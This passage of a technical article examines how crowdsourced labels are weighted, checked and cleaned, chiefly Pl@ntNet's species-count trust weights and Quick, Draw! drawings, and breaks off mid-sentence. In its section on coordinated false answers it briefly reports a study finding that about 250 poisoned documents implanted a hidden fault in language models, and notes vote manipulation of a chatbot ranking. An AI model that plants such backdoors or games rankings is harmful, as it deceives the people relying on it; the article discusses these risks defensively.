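It also needs enough answers to fill the tables. Lefort mentions a collection of 1,000 street and landscape photos that 59 workers sorted into eight categories. Each worker's table has 64 entries, which makes 3,776 in all. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, looked at a much larger case, the votes on Pl@ntNet's photos of wild plants in south-western Europe from 2017 to October 2023. These votes covered 11,425 species and came from 823,251 users, so the tables would have

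$$11{,}425^2 \times 823{,}251 \approx 1.07 \times 10^{14}$$

entries. The users cast only 9 million votes, which leaves about 12 million unknown numbers for every vote. A program could save memory by storing only the cells it has evidence for, but it would still know almost nothing about most people. The average user voted 11 times, and 310,564 users voted once.

A simpler method gives each user a single number, the share of their votes that match the majority. Pl@ntNet's team rejected this too. Joly, Bonnet and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cooperative learning for biodiversity monitoring* that a user can have a high success rate by identifying only a few very common species. Someone who has confirmed 50 dandelions scores 100%, while a botanist who identifies difficult grasses may score lower because amateurs who are wrong outvote them.

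### Pl@ntNet counts species

Pl@ntNet bases a user's trust weight on how many different species the user has identified. An observation is one or more photos of the same plant, and the species name proposed by the person who shares it counts as a vote like any other user's. Lefort and colleagues give the algorithm, which runs in these steps:

1. Give every user a weight of 0.74.
2. For each observation, add up the weights of the users behind each proposed species. The species with the highest total becomes the label.
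3. Record that total as the label's confidence.
4. Divide the confidence by the weight of all the votes on the observation. Lefort and colleagues call the result accuracy, but it measures agreement among the voters, who may all be wrong.
5. Mark the observation as valid if its confidence is at least 2 and its agreement at least 0.7. Valid observations are the only ones that train the model.
6. For each user, count the species that the user has named correctly, meaning in agreement with the current labels. A species counts as one if the user identified it in a valid observation of their own, and as a tenth if they did so only by voting on other people's. Round the sum to get $n$.
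7. Give each user a new weight:

$$w = n^{0.5} - n^{0.2} + 0.74.$$

8. Go back to step 2 with the new weights, and stop when the results no longer change.

A user's own observations count ten times as much as votes on other people's photos, because a person standing next to a plant can see more than the photo shows, such as where it grows. Voting correctly on 80 species therefore earns the same weight as photographing and naming eight.

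| Species identified | Weight | Can the user validate an observation alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.74 | no |
| 2 | 1.01 | no |
| 5 | 1.60 | no |
| 7 | 1.91 | no |
| 8 | 2.05 | yes |
| 30 | 4.24 | yes |
| 100 | 8.23 | yes |
| 1,145 | 30.49 | yes |

The square root makes the weight grow more slowly than the number of species, so people who know similar numbers of species have similar weights. Subtracting $n^{0.2}$ lowers beginners' weights but has little effect on experts'. The constant, $\ln 2.1$, gives a user with two species a weight of about 1, which separates people who come back from those who try the app once. The last row uses the species count that Joly and colleagues gave for Pierre Bonnet, a botanist on the team.

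A lone vote always has an agreement of 1, so a single user's observation is valid once that user's weight reaches 2. A user with seven species has a weight of 1.91 and one with eight has 2.05, so Lefort and colleagues call users with eight or more species self-validating. Three newcomers who agree have a combined weight of 2.23, which is also enough to make an observation valid, but two have only 1.48.

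Suppose two newcomers identify a plant as species A and a user with eight species identifies it as species B. Species B wins by 2.05 to 1.48 and its confidence is above 2, but its agreement is only 2.05 / 3.54 = 0.58, so the observation is invalid and stays out of training. A third newcomer voting for B raises the agreement to 0.65, which is still too low. A fourth raises it to just over 0.70, which makes the observation valid.

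Users can question an expert's label more easily than they can replace it. If someone with 30 species has validated an observation alone, one vote for another species from a user with seven species lowers the agreement to 0.69 and removes the observation from training. A user would need 141 species to make the new name valid without help. This is reasonable for training data, where a missing example usually does less harm than a wrong one.

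Eight species is a low threshold. A user's weight is the same for every kind of plant, so someone could reach eight with common garden flowers and then validate their own photos of orchids. Mistakes don't directly lower the weight, so someone who has named eight species correctly and 100 wrongly has the same weight as someone who has named eight correctly and none wrongly. If nobody checks a self-validating user's photo, the algorithm counts its label as correct, so the user's weight can grow from mistakes. Lefort and colleagues calibrated the weight formula's parameters internally to match what the team already believed about its users.

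The live service updates the results every night. Joly and colleagues write that the program recalculates only the users and observations affected by new activity, which takes two to three hours. Pl@ntNet also lets users vote on the pictures. According to Pl@ntNet's *FAQ*, an observation is invalid until it has enough votes for both the quality of its pictures and its species name.

### The comparison with experts

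To test the method, Lefort and colleagues needed correct answers, but they could not check all 6.7 million observations, so they looked for experts among Pl@ntNet's users. Known botanists recommended some, and the others had confirmed their experience with Tela Botanica, a network of botanists. The 98 experts had voted on 26,811 of the observations. The team treated their votes as correct, after removing four observations on which the experts disagreed.

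The test compared Pl@ntNet's algorithm with three others: majority voting, voting weighted by agreement with the majority, and a two-thirds rule. The two-thirds rule gives everyone an equal vote and requires at least two votes and two-thirds agreement. iNaturalist, a website where people identify each other's photos of wildlife, uses this rule as part of its system. An observation that a method rejected as invalid counted as wrong.

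| Method | Labels matching the experts' | Expert-named species kept in disputed cases | Observations discarded from the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 97% | 71% | none |
| Votes weighted by agreement with the majority | 98% | 73% | none |
| Two-thirds rule | 60% | 41% | 77% |
| Pl@ntNet | 99% | almost 90% | some, but fewer than the two-thirds rule |

The two-thirds rule's 60% accuracy is low mainly because the rule needs at least two votes, and only 17,125 of the 26,811 observations had that many. It could not have scored above 64%. On observations with enough votes, it gave a valid label matching the expert's about 94% of the time. In disputed cases, its valid labels were also more precise than those of majority voting. Its main weakness is that it discards so many observations, because those in the full collection have an average of only 1.3 votes.

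Discarding data hurts rare species most, because the model cannot learn to recognise a species that has no valid observations. The difference between 41% and 90% of species therefore matters more to an operator than the difference between 97% and 99% of labels. Pl@ntNet itself still rejects many observations. In 2023 Joly and colleagues counted 7.9 million valid observations among the 16.6 million shared worldwide, or 48%.

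The other methods also score high partly because the votes they combine include the experts' own. In the 9,686 observations with a single vote, that vote was the expert's, so majority voting could not disagree with it. Pl@ntNet's algorithm gives a large weight to anyone who has identified many species, which probably includes most of the 98 experts. Its 99% score shows that, as intended, it usually agrees with the experts without being told who they are. The test doesn't measure how often labels are right when no expert has voted.

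The 1,263 observations on which voters disagreed are a better test of the methods, and Pl@ntNet's algorithm had the best precision and recall on them. Precision is the share of a method's labels for a species that are right, and recall is the share of that species' observations that the method labels correctly. The experts' answers may be wrong for some of the disputed observations, because plants are harder to identify from a photo than in the field.

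Majority voting may be good enough for an operator with a small collection, particularly if every input gets three or more independent votes. Trust weights are more useful when most inputs have one or two votes and the contributors range from beginners to professionals.

### Giving the model a vote

Many observations never receive votes, though the model can predict a label for all of them. Lefort and colleagues tested counting these predictions as votes. They first treated the model as one more user, but its weight grew so much that its votes outweighed those of the human users.

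The formula would give the model a large weight because it votes on every observation and recognises far more species than almost any person. Suppose it agreed with the current labels on 8,000 species. Even if each species counted for only a tenth, $n$ would be 800 and the model's weight would be 25.2. It could then validate its own answer for any observation that nobody else had voted on. A botanist with 1,145 species who corrected it would win the vote by 30.5 to 25.2, but the agreement would be only 0.55, so the corrected observation would be invalid. The model's votes would also help to set the labels that determine its own weight. The next version would train mostly on the predictions of the last one, a feedback loop that can make a model's mistakes permanent.

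Lefort and colleagues therefore fixed the model's weight. It had to be less than 2, so that the model could not validate anything alone, but high enough for the model to cast doubt on mistakes by inexperienced users. More than a million observations have exactly two votes. If two users just short of self-validating, with a weight of 1.95 each, made the same mistake, the model would need a weight $w$ such that

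$$\frac{3.9}{3.9 + w} < 0.7, \qquad \text{or } w > 1.67.$$

They rounded this up to 1.7 and compared a model that always votes with this weight, one that can only make observations invalid, and one that votes only when it gives its answer a high enough probability. The last worked best with a cut-off of 0.7 and also kept the most data.

In the dispute between two newcomers and the user with eight species, a confident model vote for species B raises the agreement from 0.58 to 3.75 / 5.24 = 0.72, which makes the observation valid. If the model votes for species A, the label changes to A, but the agreement is only 0.61, so the observation remains invalid.

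The cap has a weakness when only one person has voted. A newcomer who accepts the model's suggestion has a weight of 0.74, and the model's vote brings the total to 2.44 with perfect agreement. The observation becomes valid, although the newcomer may only have tapped the suggested name. Some of the extra data kept by the best version probably comes from such cases. The comparison with experts can't show how many of these labels are wrong, because every observation in it had an expert's vote. Lefort's slides, *Cooperative data enrichment algorithms*, list redundancy among the dangers of a model vote, since the model already guides the users. An operator could reduce this problem by counting the model's vote only when someone typed the name before seeing a suggestion.

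The cut-off also relies on the model's probabilities, which were inaccurate. Across all the expert-labelled observations, the model was right more often than its probabilities implied. On the disputed ones, it was overconfident in its highest predictions, which made up about half of that set. A probability of 0.7 was therefore least reliable on the disputed observations, where a model vote could matter most. Lefort and colleagues advise recalibrating the model before using the method. One way is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that, for example, answers with a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time.

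### Pl@ntNet in 2026

Pl@ntNet still uses trust weights. *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API* (Bourel, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service covers 85,000 species and has 9 million registered users, who have publicly shared 30 million observations. The team trains and tests its models on 18 million images with curated labels. In March 2026, the model's first guess from a single photo was right for 88.6% of images sampled from that collection.

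Those test labels went through the same voting system as the training labels, so the test would not reveal mistakes the two sets share. Outside collections are better evidence. The model scored 86.4% on Swiss plant photos and 72.1% on iNaturalist photos, which were smaller than Pl@ntNet recommends.

It is not entirely clear whether the live service gives the model a formal vote. Bourel and colleagues mention only votes by users, although the first label on an observation may be the model's suggestion. *Pl@ntNet observations* (Affouard, Joly and colleagues, 2023) describes a confidence score for the records that Pl@ntNet publishes through GBIF, an international biodiversity database. The score draws on both the model's output and the names that members proposed. The records must also come from a contributor above a minimum reputation score. According to its *OpenData* page, Pl@ntNet publishes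 identifications with no human validation as a separate dataset, so anyone using the data can leave them out.

Pl@ntNet has recently given people more ways to check an observation. According to its release notes, *Utgaveinfo* (2026), curators can vote as curators and review observations in bulk, and users can report problems with them. Users can also identify a plant only to its genus or family, or mark an identification as doubtful. These options should reduce guessing, because someone who recognises an oak but not its species can still give a correct answer. INRAE, one of the French research institutes behind the service, warns in *Pl@ntNet, a success story* (2026) that data quality could decline if experts stopped validating what the AI uses and produces.

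### Words in place of drawings

A contributor may know the right answer and give another, to win a game, amuse friends or damage the model. Operators rarely publish how often this happens, but *DrawMon* (Bansal, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reports the rate of one kind of cheating in a drawing game. One player drew a word or phrase for a randomly chosen partner to guess. The rules banned writing, but players wrote the answer or a hint, sometimes a single letter, in 478 of 3,220 sessions (15%). Their partners had little reason to complain because the writing helped them win.

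Some Quick, Draw! players write too, though they have less to gain, since a network trained on drawings may not be able to read.

Bansal and colleagues trained a neural network to find writing on the canvas. In a trial with 23 players and 145 sessions, the system checked each canvas every second and warned the players when it found text. The players drawing let 62 alerts stand and dismissed 32 as false, and guessers reported six cases that the system missed, which gives a precision of 66% and a recall of 91%. Both figures depend on honest reports from people who might be cheating. A player caught writing could dismiss a correct alert. A guesser who benefited from the writing had no reason to report text that the system missed, so the true recall may be lower.

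Writing was also unusually common in the trial, appearing in 69 of its 145 sessions. When writing is rare, most alerts will be false. If 100 of 10,000 drawings contain words, a detector that catches 91 of them but also flags 5% of the rest will flag 586 drawings, of which only 16% contain words. Bansal and colleagues found that their detector confused letters with drawings that resemble them, such as mountains, so an operator that deleted every flagged drawing would lose good drawings of mountains. It is safer to have people check the flagged drawings. In a set with one label per drawing, they can also discard written words without deciding whether the player meant any harm.

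### Offensive drawings

A few obscene sketches among the many thousands in a Quick, Draw! category will barely affect recognition. They do more harm when other players, including schoolchildren, see them on the results screen.

An operator can use a stricter check for the drawings it shows than for those it trains on. A few hundred drawings per category are enough for a results screen, and people can check them all. For the rest, a trained filter can remove the kinds of drawing that moderators have already rejected, though it will miss new kinds. A model that generates drawings needs the stricter check on all its training data, because it may reproduce drawings it was trained on.

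### Coordinated false answers

Voting protects much better against a lone joker than against a group. Every method in this section treats agreement as evidence, assuming that people judged separately. Friends who agree on an answer in advance break that assumption. The ESP Game made this harder by pairing strangers at random, but Pl@ntNet's users can look up an observation and vote on it. Because each observation gets so few votes, a small group can outweigh everyone else who has looked at it. Dawid and Skene's method would have the same problem if a group held the majority on the items it targeted, because the method would then treat the honest voters as unreliable.

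Trust weights work best against people who contribute only briefly. The 310,564 users who voted only once in the south-western European data have a weight of 0.74 each, so a joke label from one of them cannot reach the training set unless others support it. The weights protect little against someone who identifies plants honestly for months and then starts submitting false labels, or against someone who takes over an expert's account. If voters overturned one false label by a user with 1,145 species, that user would lose at most one species from the count.

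The reward can also encourage well-meaning users to submit bad labels. Pl@ntNet ranks its users by the number of species in their validated observations. Joly and colleagues cite people's love of leaderboards as a reason to make scores easy to understand. But a self-validating user rises by adding a new species, even if the name is wrong. An operator that publishes a ranking could count only observations that someone else has confirmed.

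False labels matter more in small categories. A thousand wrong drawings would make up under 1% of a Quick, Draw! category, while five wrong photos could outnumber the correct ones for a rare plant. A large overall collection may give little protection. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to insert a hidden fault in language models of very different sizes, the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number does not carry over to a plant recogniser, which learns differently from models that generate text, but the result is a reason not to judge the risk only by the percentage of bad data.

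Ratings are open to the same kind of manipulation. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranked chat assistants by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers was better. In early 2025 researchers working with its developers estimated from an offline simulation that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the ranking. They recommended measures such as logins and limits on how fast people can vote, which would make manipulation harder but not impossible.

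### Limits and checks on contributions

Limiting each person's share of the data works similarly. If an operator trains on at most 20 drawings of each thing per account, someone who wants to add 1,000 false ducks needs 50 accounts. The limit is only as effective as the check on new accounts, and a game that lets anyone play without logging in can hardly enforce it. Asking for a phone number would make extra accounts harder to get, but it would require collecting personal data from every player, including children, which is probably not justified for a drawing game. A plant app already has accounts, and its rare species need more protection.

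Limits on how much each person can contribute also discard honest work. A few enthusiasts often contribute a large share of the data, and in a plant app they may be the only people who can name the rare species. An operator can exempt contributors whose work curators have checked and approved, or keep the extra examples and give each one less weight in training.

A moderator who reviews contributions one at a time may miss a group whose votes each look reasonable. The patterns are easier to see in the logs:

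- Many new accounts vote for the same unusual answer within a few hours.
- One category suddenly gets many more contributions than usual.
- Two accounts nearly always vote on the same inputs and agree.

None of these patterns proves bad faith, since a school class on a field trip might produce all of them. The operator can hold the contributions back from training while someone looks at a sample.

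Confident learning, which compares labels with a model's predictions, can find scattered false labels but may miss consistent ones. If many photos of one species carry the same wrong name, a model trained on some of them will predict that name for the others, so their labels will look correct. To find these errors, an operator needs examples whose labels it has independent reason to trust, such as photos that botanists took in the field. It can train one version of the model with a suspicious batch and one without, then compare their accuracy on these examples in each category, because errors on one rare species would barely change the overall accuracy.

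Pl@ntNet's users can overturn a valid observation at any time, and the nightly update then removes it from the valid set, but this doesn't correct a model that has already trained on it. An operator that records which contributions went into each version can tell whether a false label reached the model and retrain sooner if the damage is serious.

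## Training on examples that are partly wrong

Votes and moderators catch many wrong labels, but some always get through, and Quick, Draw! has no votes. An operator can throw out the examples it doubts, keep everything and rely on the correct labels to outnumber the wrong ones, or keep everything and build the expected errors into the training calculation. The best choice depends mostly on how much data the operator has and whether the wrong labels follow a pattern.

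### Scattered errors and patterned errors

Keeping every example takes the least work, and it preserves the clumsy or unusual drawings that a recogniser needs in its training data. It works best when the wrong labels are scattered. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 drawings of saws have the wrong label. If those labels are spread evenly over the other 344 categories, each category gets about three. The network is then trained towards "saw" 9,000 times and towards "duck" about three times, so "saw" remains its best guess. Evenly spread errors would have to affect more than 99% of the labels before "saw" stopped being the most common one.

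If all 1,000 wrong labels are "see saw", the network learns to give a drawing of a saw a 10% chance of being a seesaw. If more than half of the saws had that label, "see saw" would become its first guess. Collecting more drawings would not help, because the same share of them would be mislabeled "see saw".

In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), Patrini, Rozza and colleagues tested both kinds of error by deliberately changing correct labels. One of their collections, CIFAR-100, has small photos in 100 categories grouped into families of five, such as beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. For random errors, they changed a label to any other category, and for systematic errors, they changed it to the next category in the family, so a beaver became a dolphin. The table gives the share of correctly labelled test photos that the network got right. The two correction methods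 in the lower rows use a separate table of error rates.

| Training method | No added errors | 20% random | 20% systematic | 60% systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.5% | 57.9% | 63.5% | 17.1% |
| Corrected with the true error rates | 68.8% | 64.0% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Corrected with estimated error rates | 68.1% | 58.6% | 64.2% | 15.9% |

Ordinary training collapsed at 60% systematic errors, when most beavers had the label "dolphin". At 20%, however, random errors did more damage than systematic ones. The network can still learn something about aquatic mammals from a beaver labelled "dolphin", but it learns nothing useful from one labelled "truck". CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training photos per category, too few for random errors to average out fully. Quick, Draw! has more than 140,000 drawings per category, so random errors should do much less damage there. Patrini and colleagues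 ran these experiments only once, so differences of a point or so mean little.

### The noise matrix

An operator that knows which confusions occur can describe them in a noise matrix, $T$. The entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example whose true category is $i$ is labeled $j$. The matrix resembles the table that the Dawid–Skene method builds for each voter, but it covers the whole collection.

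In an invented example with two categories, 1,000 drawings have the label "saw" and all of them show saws. Another 1,000 have the label "see saw", but 100 of these show saws. There are therefore 1,100 saws and 900 seesaws, which gives this matrix:

| What the drawing shows | Labelled "saw" | Labelled "see saw" |
|---|---|---|
| Saw | 1,000 / 1,100 = 0.909 | 100 / 1,100 = 0.091 |
| Seesaw | 0 | 1 |

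Patrini and colleagues call the most successful use of the matrix forward correction. The network outputs a probability $p_i$ for each thing that the drawing might show. Before computing the loss, the training program uses the matrix to turn these into probabilities for the labels:

$$q_j = \sum_i p_i\,T_{ij}, \qquad L = -\ln q_{\text{label}}.$$

Suppose the network is given a saw labelled "see saw" and assigns a probability of 0.95 to "saw" and 0.05 to "see saw". The ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$. With the correction, the probability of the label "see saw" is 0.95 × 0.091 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.136, and the loss is 1.99. The loss is smaller because the matrix allows for some saws having this label.

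Averaged over many drawings of saws, the ordinary loss is lowest when the network gives even a perfect drawing 91% for "saw" and 9% for "see saw", matching the shares of the labels. The corrected loss is lowest when the network gives "saw" 100%, because multiplying by the matrix then produces the 91% and 9%.

Both networks would label a clear drawing of a saw correctly, but they differ on some ambiguous drawings. If an unfinished drawing has a 52% chance of being a saw, the ordinary network gives "saw" a probability of only 0.52 × 0.909 = 47% and guesses "see saw". In this example, the correction changes the first guess for drawings whose chance of being a saw is between 50% and 55%.

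A corrected network can also serve two products. AutoDraw would use $p$, the probabilities for what the drawing shows, and the game would use $q$, the probabilities for the prompt word.

Patrini and colleagues also tested a backward correction, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. In the example, the corrected loss for a drawing labelled "saw" would be 1.1 times the loss for "saw" minus 0.1 times the loss for "see saw". Averaged over all saws, the corrected loss equals the loss that correct labels would have given. But it can become negative, and inverting the matrix can cause numerical problems. Forward correction usually worked better.

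### Where the matrix comes from

Forward correction almost completely undid the 60% systematic errors on CIFAR-100 when it used the true matrix, but did no better than ordinary training when it used an estimated one. This is the method's main weakness, because operators usually have to estimate the matrix. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) also warns that a large estimation error can significantly reduce accuracy.

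Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix without any checked labels:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labels as they are.
2. For each category, find an example that the network is almost certain belongs to it.
3. Use the network's probabilities for that example as the category's row of the matrix.
4. Train again with the correction.

If the network gives its clearest saw 91% for "saw" and 9% for "see saw", the row for saws is right. The method needs at least one unmistakable example of each category and a network whose probabilities are accurate. Patrini and colleagues suspect that the method failed on CIFAR-100 because there were too few photos per category. The amount of mislabeling is another likely cause. When 60% of beavers but only 40% of dolphins are labeled "dolphin", the photo that the network most confidently calls a dolphin is probably a beaver.

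For Quick, Draw!, the full matrix would have 345 × 345 = 119,025 entries, far too many to estimate from a few thousand hand-checked drawings. An operator could fill in the confusions it has found and assume that the other labels are right. Like confident learning, the matrix cannot represent scribbles or written words, so the operator would still have to remove those. The matrix also treats all drawings of one category alike.

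Researchers still use forward correction. *FedEFC* (2025) applies it to federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and send the operator only changes to the model. Each device estimates its own matrix, whose entries give the probability of the true category given the label, the reverse of the definition above. In the example, 10% of the drawings labelled "see saw" are saws, while 9.1% of saws have that label. If the collection had 10,000 drawings labelled "saw", only 1% of saws would be labelled "see saw", but 10% of the drawings labelled "see saw" would still be saws. An operator that combines software from two sources should check which definition each one uses.

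The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes other methods that don't need a matrix. Reweighting gives doubtful examples less influence, and label refurbishment trains the model on a blend of the given label and its own prediction. When many categories look alike, refurbishment may replace a correct label with a wrong one, which the model then learns from.

### Adding a small set of checked labels

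Patrini and colleagues also used Clothing1M, a collection with real labeling errors. It has a million photos of clothes in 14 categories with unreliable labels, and another 50,000 training photos with clean labels.

| Training data and method | Accuracy on clean test photos |
|---|---|
| 1 million unreliable labels, ordinary training | 68.9% |
| 1 million unreliable labels, forward correction | 69.8% |
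| 50,000 clean labels only | 75.2% |
| 1 million with forward correction, then the 50,000 clean ones | 80.4% |

Training on the clean set beat training on an unreliable set 20 times its size by more than five points, and using both was better still. The correction added less than a point when the network trained only on the million unreliably labeled photos. It is unclear how much the correction contributed to the 80.4%, because Patrini and colleagues did not have time to repeat the last step with a network trained in the ordinary way. Most of the gain probably came from the clean labels.

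Most operators don't have to choose between quantity and quality, because they can train on all their drawings first and finish on a checked sample. Checking 50,000 drawings would cost about $2,500 if five people each spent five seconds on every drawing and were paid $7.20 an hour. The sample should include hurried and clumsy drawings, or the last stage of training will make the network worse at recognizing them.

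### The 2018 Kaggle contest

The contest Deselaers and Walker announced in September 2018 was a large test of learning from imperfect drawings. It ran for two months on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Google gave contestants 50 million drawings from 340 categories, with the prompt words as labels, and tested their systems on 112,000 hand-labelled drawings. A system could make three guesses per drawing, earning a full point if the first was right, half a point for the second and a third of a point for the third.

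The winning team among 1,316 scored 95.48%. Nguyen-Xuan and Lee's entry, described in *Sketch Recognition Using LSTM with Attention Mechanism and Minimum Cost Flow Algorithm*, came 11th with 95.04%. They used the full collection, including the wrong labels, and combined six networks that processed each drawing as a picture with one that processed its strokes in order. The first guess was right for 90.4% of the drawings with the best picture network, 89.3% with the stroke network, and 91.7% with the combination.

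In *10 Lessons Learned From Participating in Google AI Challenge*, Bouteillon (2018) reports that his team scored 94.5%. The team probably got nearer 91% of the drawings right on its first guess, not roughly 94.5% as he suggests, because the score included credit for second and third guesses. He also found that networks trained from scratch on doodles eventually outperformed networks first trained on photos. One of his small networks, trained only on the doodles, would have come about 104th.

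The winners also exploited the test set, which seemed to have about 330 drawings in every category. They adjusted their guesses so that each category got about that many, which raised their score by 0.7 points from about 94.8%. Nguyen-Xuan and Lee used a similar method, which in one case changed the answer for a drawing of a cow that their networks had taken for a raccoon, a panda or a rabbit. Bouteillon's team came 46th and worked out afterwards that the same adjustment would have lifted it to ninth. A live game can't do this, because it has to guess each drawing as the player makes it.

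Networks in the contest reached about 90% accuracy on first guesses, even though roughly one in ten labels in the training collection fails a human check. The results don't show how much the wrong labels lowered accuracy, since that would require training the same networks on clean labels. Google's announcement gave no score for its production model, so the size of the improvement over it is unknown. The networks and graphics cards of 2018 are long out of date, so these scores are of historical interest.

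### What a large collection cannot fix

Nguyen-Xuan and Lee had so many training drawings that they did not use augmentation, the common technique of distorting drawings to add variety. That was reasonable for a contest whose test drawings came from the same game. In *A Sketch Recognition Learning Journey*, Nguyen (2026) found that training without augmentation was not enough for drawings from elsewhere. His network for 25 Quick, Draw! categories was right on 95.4% of held-out drawings from the game, but on 55.3% of 1,760 sketches from TU-Berlin, the older and more careful collection. He retrained it on drawings with varied line widths and a random wobble, which lowered its accuracy on the game's drawings by 0.28 percentage points but raised it on the TU-Berlin sketches to 78.6%.

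Nguyen also ran into a limit on accuracy that an operator might easily blame on label errors. Over several runs, his accuracy stuck at 92.6% because the 28-by-28-pixel images were too coarse to show the difference between a crescent moon and a circle. When he rendered the images from the original strokes at 128 by 128 pixels, accuracy rose to 94.6% with the labels unchanged.

### Keeping the best half per cent

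Discarding doubtful examples makes sense when a wrong example does more harm than a missing one. This is usually true of a model that generates drawings, because it imitates whatever it trains on. For *PenGPT*, Greydanus first cut the 50.4 million public drawings to 14.1 million, using the game's recognition result, limits on line length and number of strokes, and a small classifier. Line length had to fall between the 50th and 98th percentiles for the drawing's category, and number of strokes between the 25th and 99th. Greydanus then kept only the best drawings, which made up 0.5% of the original set.

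He then ranked the remaining drawings by his quality score, adjusted for the classifier's confidence, and kept the best in each category, with no category more than twice the size of another. He had fitted the score only to pairs of drawings of the same subject from the same source, so that it could not favour subjects that are easy to draw.

He combined the 252,148 drawings he kept with others from nine more sources, 477,670 in all, and trained a model to draw from a typed phrase. He then changed one part of the recipe at a time. A separate model judged how often each drawing matched its own prompt better than any other:

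| Version | Category names | Longer phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 75.6% | 43.3% |
| Without augmentation | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Much smaller network | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| Quick, Draw! drawings only | 73.5% | 36.7% |

Augmentation mattered most. Without it, the model started to memorise its training drawings and stopped following prompts. The extra sources helped mainly with longer phrases. Greydanus credits the data for much of *PenGPT*'s performance. The drawings the filter kept averaged 6.2 out of 10 in blind ratings, against 3.9 for random ones, which shows that it selected better drawings. But none of these experiments trained the drawing model on unfiltered drawings, so they don't show how much the filter improved the model. The judge also belonged to the same family of models that turns prompts into the generator's input, which may have inflated the results.

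Unlike *PenGPT*, a recogniser has to cope with hurried drawings, so it needs a much milder filter. Even deleting the drawings that confident learning flagged in Quick, Draw! would remove about 1.7 million whose labels most checkers accepted. The collection is large enough to lose that many, but hard examples would be overrepresented among them.

Overall accuracy may not show the damage, particularly if the operator filters the test set in the same way. The operator can check for it by comparing the share of discarded drawings across categories, countries and devices. If the filter removes 5% of the drawings made on laptops and 30% of those made on phones, the new version will probably do worse for phone users.

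### When crowd drawings are still needed

General-purpose vision models can now recognise many drawings without special training, so a new operator may not need millions of its own drawings. But Park and colleagues found that image models tend to give the right category a lower probability on Quick, Draw! doodles than on more careful sketches. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) reports that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, also did comparatively badly on these doodles.

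Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) found in *O3SLM* that open vision-language models struggled with crude sketches, for example when they had to find the sketched object in a photo. They trained an older open model on sketches that a program had made from photos, then on a mixture that included Quick, Draw! drawings. The trained model outperformed the other open models and two commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The mixture had only 200 to 350 sketches per category, which suggests that adapting a general model takes far fewer drawings than training a recogniser from scratch.

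Newer models are much better at predicting how people draw, but that is a different skill from recognising a drawing. Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026), in *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, gave nine models a sketch, the name of the object and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked for the order in which someone had drawn them. The best answers came close to the usual human order. But the models had been given the object's name, and tests with blank or mismatched sketches showed that they produced the order mostly from language. In a pilot study, models also got worse at locating an object's parts as sketches became more abstract. None of these studies measured how well the strongest models of late 2026 recognise Quick, Draw! doodles, and those models may do much better.

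Crowd drawings remain useful for a model that has to be small and fast. Nguyen's network takes up less than a megabyte and needs about a millisecond per drawing on an ordinary processor, so a game can run it repeatedly while the player draws. Such a network has to learn from unfinished drawings, which players supply in large numbers. An operator without a time limit could start with a general model and a few hundred checked drawings per category, then collect more only for the categories the model gets wrong.

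## Retraining without letting the model confirm its own mistakes

Training can still work with many wrong labels if the errors are unrelated to the model being trained. Once a model is in use, the errors often depend on it, because its guesses affect which inputs the operator keeps, its suggestions become labels, and people change what they draw or photograph in response to it. Some of these feedback loops fade after a few rounds of retraining, and others make a small mistake permanent.

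### Keeping only what the model recognises

Filtering on the recognised flag takes no extra work and removes most scribbles, but it also removes good drawings of any kind that the network recognises badly.

Suppose players make 100 drawings of a telephone, 80 of smartphones and 20 of old handsets. The network recognises 90% of the smartphones and 40% of the handsets. If the operator keeps only recognised drawings, it gets 72 smartphones and 8 handsets, so handsets make up 20% of what players drew but 10% of the training set. The next version has learned from fewer handsets and might recognise only 25% of them. If players draw the same mix again and the network still recognises 72 smartphones, the operator keeps only 5 handsets, which is 6.5% of the 77 drawings in the new training set.

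Every drawing in the kept data has the right label, so nothing looks wrong. The fall from 40% to 25% is the uncertain step. In a category of 140,000 drawings, a 10% share is still 14,000 handsets, which is probably enough for the network to keep recognising them, and the loop would stop there. But if a plant app has 20 photos of a species and only four show the fruit, losing two of those four could matter a lot.

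The filter does more harm when a drawing is ambiguous. Suppose 60% of the players who draw a certain four-legged shape mean a cow and 40% mean a dog, and the network always guesses "cow". Only the drawings meant as cows pass the filter. The next network learns that this shape is always a cow, when it should have learned that it's a cow 60% of the time. Quick, Draw! is somewhat protected from this because its network makes several guesses per round.

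Users also adapt to the model, for example by copying what they see on the results screen. If the second round had the same mix of drawings as the first training set, with 10% handsets, the filter would leave only 3%.

Other users give up. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes how people from a group with low admission rates may stop applying, until the group disappears from the pool of candidates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using products that work badly for them. An operator could mistake the effect of these departures for progress. In the telephone example, the network recognises 80% of all drawings. If everyone who draws handsets leaves, the figure rises to 90% without any change to the network.

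### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe retraining as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

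where $\theta_t$ stands for the adjustable numbers in version $t$ of the model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ for the data that people produce while that version is in use, and $\ell$ for the loss. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to returns the same model.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

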